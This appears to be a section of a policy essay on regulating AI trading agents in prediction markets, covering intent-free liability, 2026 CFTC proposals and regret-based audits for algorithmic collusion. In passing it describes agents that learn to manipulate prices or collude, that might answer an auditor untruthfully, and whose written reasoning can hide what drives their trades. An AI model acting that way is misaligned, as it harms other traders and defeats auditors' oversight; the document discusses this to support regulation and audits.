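If regulators judged trading by its effects, they wouldn't have to decide whether a program can intend anything. Someone who relies on a false price suffers the same harm whether a person planned the manipulation or a reinforcement learner found the strategy by trial and error. Operators would also have a stronger reason to test their agents, because they could no longer escape liability by not knowing what their agents were doing.

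Effects-based rules also let smaller penalties deter manipulation. Suppose a manipulation earns $10,000, the exchange detects one in five, and a regulator can prove intent in one in four of the detected cases. The penalty then has to be at least $200,000 to remove the expected gain. If the regulator didn't have to prove intent, $50,000 would be enough.

The main objection to a rule against large price moves is that honest trades move prices too. In an LMSR market with b = 100, a trader who correctly moves the price from 0.50 to 0.70 expects to earn $8.2. If a regulator wrongly fined 1% of such traders $1,000, the expected fine would be $10, and a sensible trader would stay away. The rule could drive out the traders who correct manipulation. It would also have caught Théo's bets on Donald Trump, which were probably sincere.

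A narrower rule could prohibit specific conduct that rarely has an honest purpose. For example, an exchange could cancel any trade between accounts with the same owner, or bar traders with large positions in a Bitcoin contract from buying much Bitcoin during the seconds that determine its settlement price. This would hinder some hedgers, but they would know in advance what to avoid.

Regulators could also confiscate profits without proof of fault and impose fines only when they can show intent or recklessness. This seems fairer to an operator who didn't expect their agent to manipulate the market. But confiscation alone wouldn't deter a deliberate manipulator, who would still keep 80% of the profits on average if regulators detected one scheme in five.

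### US rules in 2026

The CFTC issued a series of proposals and warnings about prediction markets in 2026. Several deal with manipulation, but none focuses mainly on automated traders.

Its June proposal concerns contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, which the CFTC may prohibit if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The proposal sets out three general factors for that decision:

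- whether the contracts help people manage risk or provide useful information
- whether they carry a particular risk of manipulation, unclear settlement or leaked secrets
- whether the exchange is able to police them

The CFTC would count surveillance, customer identity checks and bans on likely insiders in a contract's favour. It also gives an example of price manipulation in which people planning an attack buy No to make it look unlikely and divert attention from it. These factors apply to the contract and the exchange, so it makes no difference whether the traders are people or programs.

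The test doesn't cover many of the markets in which AI developers have influence. For example, a contract on a language model's release date would not normally involve any of the listed activities. Exchanges must still ensure that such a contract is not readily susceptible to manipulation, but this general duty already existed.

The CFTC argues that prices can inform business decisions far removed from the event, and that banning a popular contract may push trading to less supervised foreign markets. The second argument is somewhat persuasive. The soldier whom prosecutors accuse of betting on the capture of Venezuela's president used a platform that had not registered with the CFTC, but the CFTC still charged him.

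Marquez (2026), in *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue*, reports opposition from gaming and financial interests. One commenter whom the CFTC cites, responding to an earlier request for views, wanted to exclude purely speculative contracts. Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, objects that the proposal would treat a failure to review a contract as approval of it, making it harder for future commissioners to change course. This is a serious concern because a contract's weaknesses may take time to appear. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which fall outside this test, had been trading for about five months when Bloomberg reported evidence of manipulation.

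The CFTC approved a final rule on 4 December, as Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026).

The September warning is more directly about outcome manipulation. It covers "mention markets", which are contracts on whether a person will say certain words, attend an event or interact with someone. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Staff Say Mention Markets Are Presumptively Open to Manipulation* that CFTC staff presume these contracts are open to manipulation and want exchanges to provide stronger evidence before listing them. The same reasoning would apply to a contract on how a chatbot will answer a question, because the chatbot's developer can change the answer.

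Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports that the October proposals would write into the CFTC's rules its view that it, not the states, has exclusive jurisdiction over prediction markets. The CFTC argues that national markets need uniform rules. If the courts agree, states probably couldn't impose their own requirements on automated traders, so any gap in federal rules would matter more.

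The December retail proposal covers marketing, incentive programs and direct access to clearing, the process that guarantees payment on trades, according to CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026). It mainly aims to protect customers, but limits on incentives could also reduce wash trading if they applied to payments for trading volume. CFTC staff had already signalled closer scrutiny of trading rewards in an August advisory, which Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026) describe in *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*.

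### Audits that need no proof of intent

An auditor can test what an agent does without deciding what it intended. One method measures regret, the extra profit that an agent could have earned with a different strategy while everyone else behaved as they did. Over T periods, the simplest version is

regret = (1/T) Σ [profit from the best fixed action − actual profit]

where the best fixed action is the one that would have earned the most in hindsight if the agent had used it in every period. In 2024, the computer scientist Jason Hartline and colleagues proposed using a stricter form of this measure to audit pricing algorithms for collusion.

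The table applies this measure to the earlier market with two speculators, assuming that both place the same order in every period.

| Each trader's order | Actual profit | Best profit against the other's order | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units (competition) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 175 units | 43.8 | 45.2 | 1.4 |
| 150 units (cartel) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 5.6 |

The regret calculation holds the other trader's orders fixed, so it ignores any punishment that a larger order might provoke. Regret would therefore be high both in a cartel that punishes cheating and among agents that learned a bias against large orders. But an agent that trades badly or holds back to avoid risk also has high regret, so a high score is a reason to investigate an agent, not proof of collusion on its own.

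Event contracts make regret harder to measure. Suppose an agent stops trading at a price of 0.65 in an LMSR market with b = 100 when the true probability is 0.70. Its average regret is 56 cents, but luck typically shifts the result of a single contract by about $10. An auditor would need about 1,400 similar contracts for the regret to reach two standard errors. With a working copy of the agent, the auditor could ask for its probability estimate and compare it with the stopping price, although the agent might not answer truthfully.

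Tran and Yu's test of forced cheating can help explain the high regret, because it shows whether a rival punishes a cheat. The researchers gave the original market and its copy the same random draws so that chance wouldn't create a difference. Even without any cheating, the agents gave the same answers in both markets only 23% to 45% of the time when the researchers used OpenAI's models through its online service, compared with 94% to 98% for models they ran themselves. An auditor without a copy of the model would therefore need to repeat the test many more times.

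The test also depends on what traders can observe. Tran and Yu told agents to punish cheating but showed them only the total flow of orders, and found no significant response when cheating occurred. The test might therefore miss attempts at punishment on an exchange that keeps traders' identities private. Reading agents' written reasoning can also miss collusion, because that reasoning may not reflect what drives their actions.

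These copied-market tests require more than trading records. Operators would have to keep each version of an agent along with its instructions and data, and developers would have to keep old models available, possibly for years after the trades.
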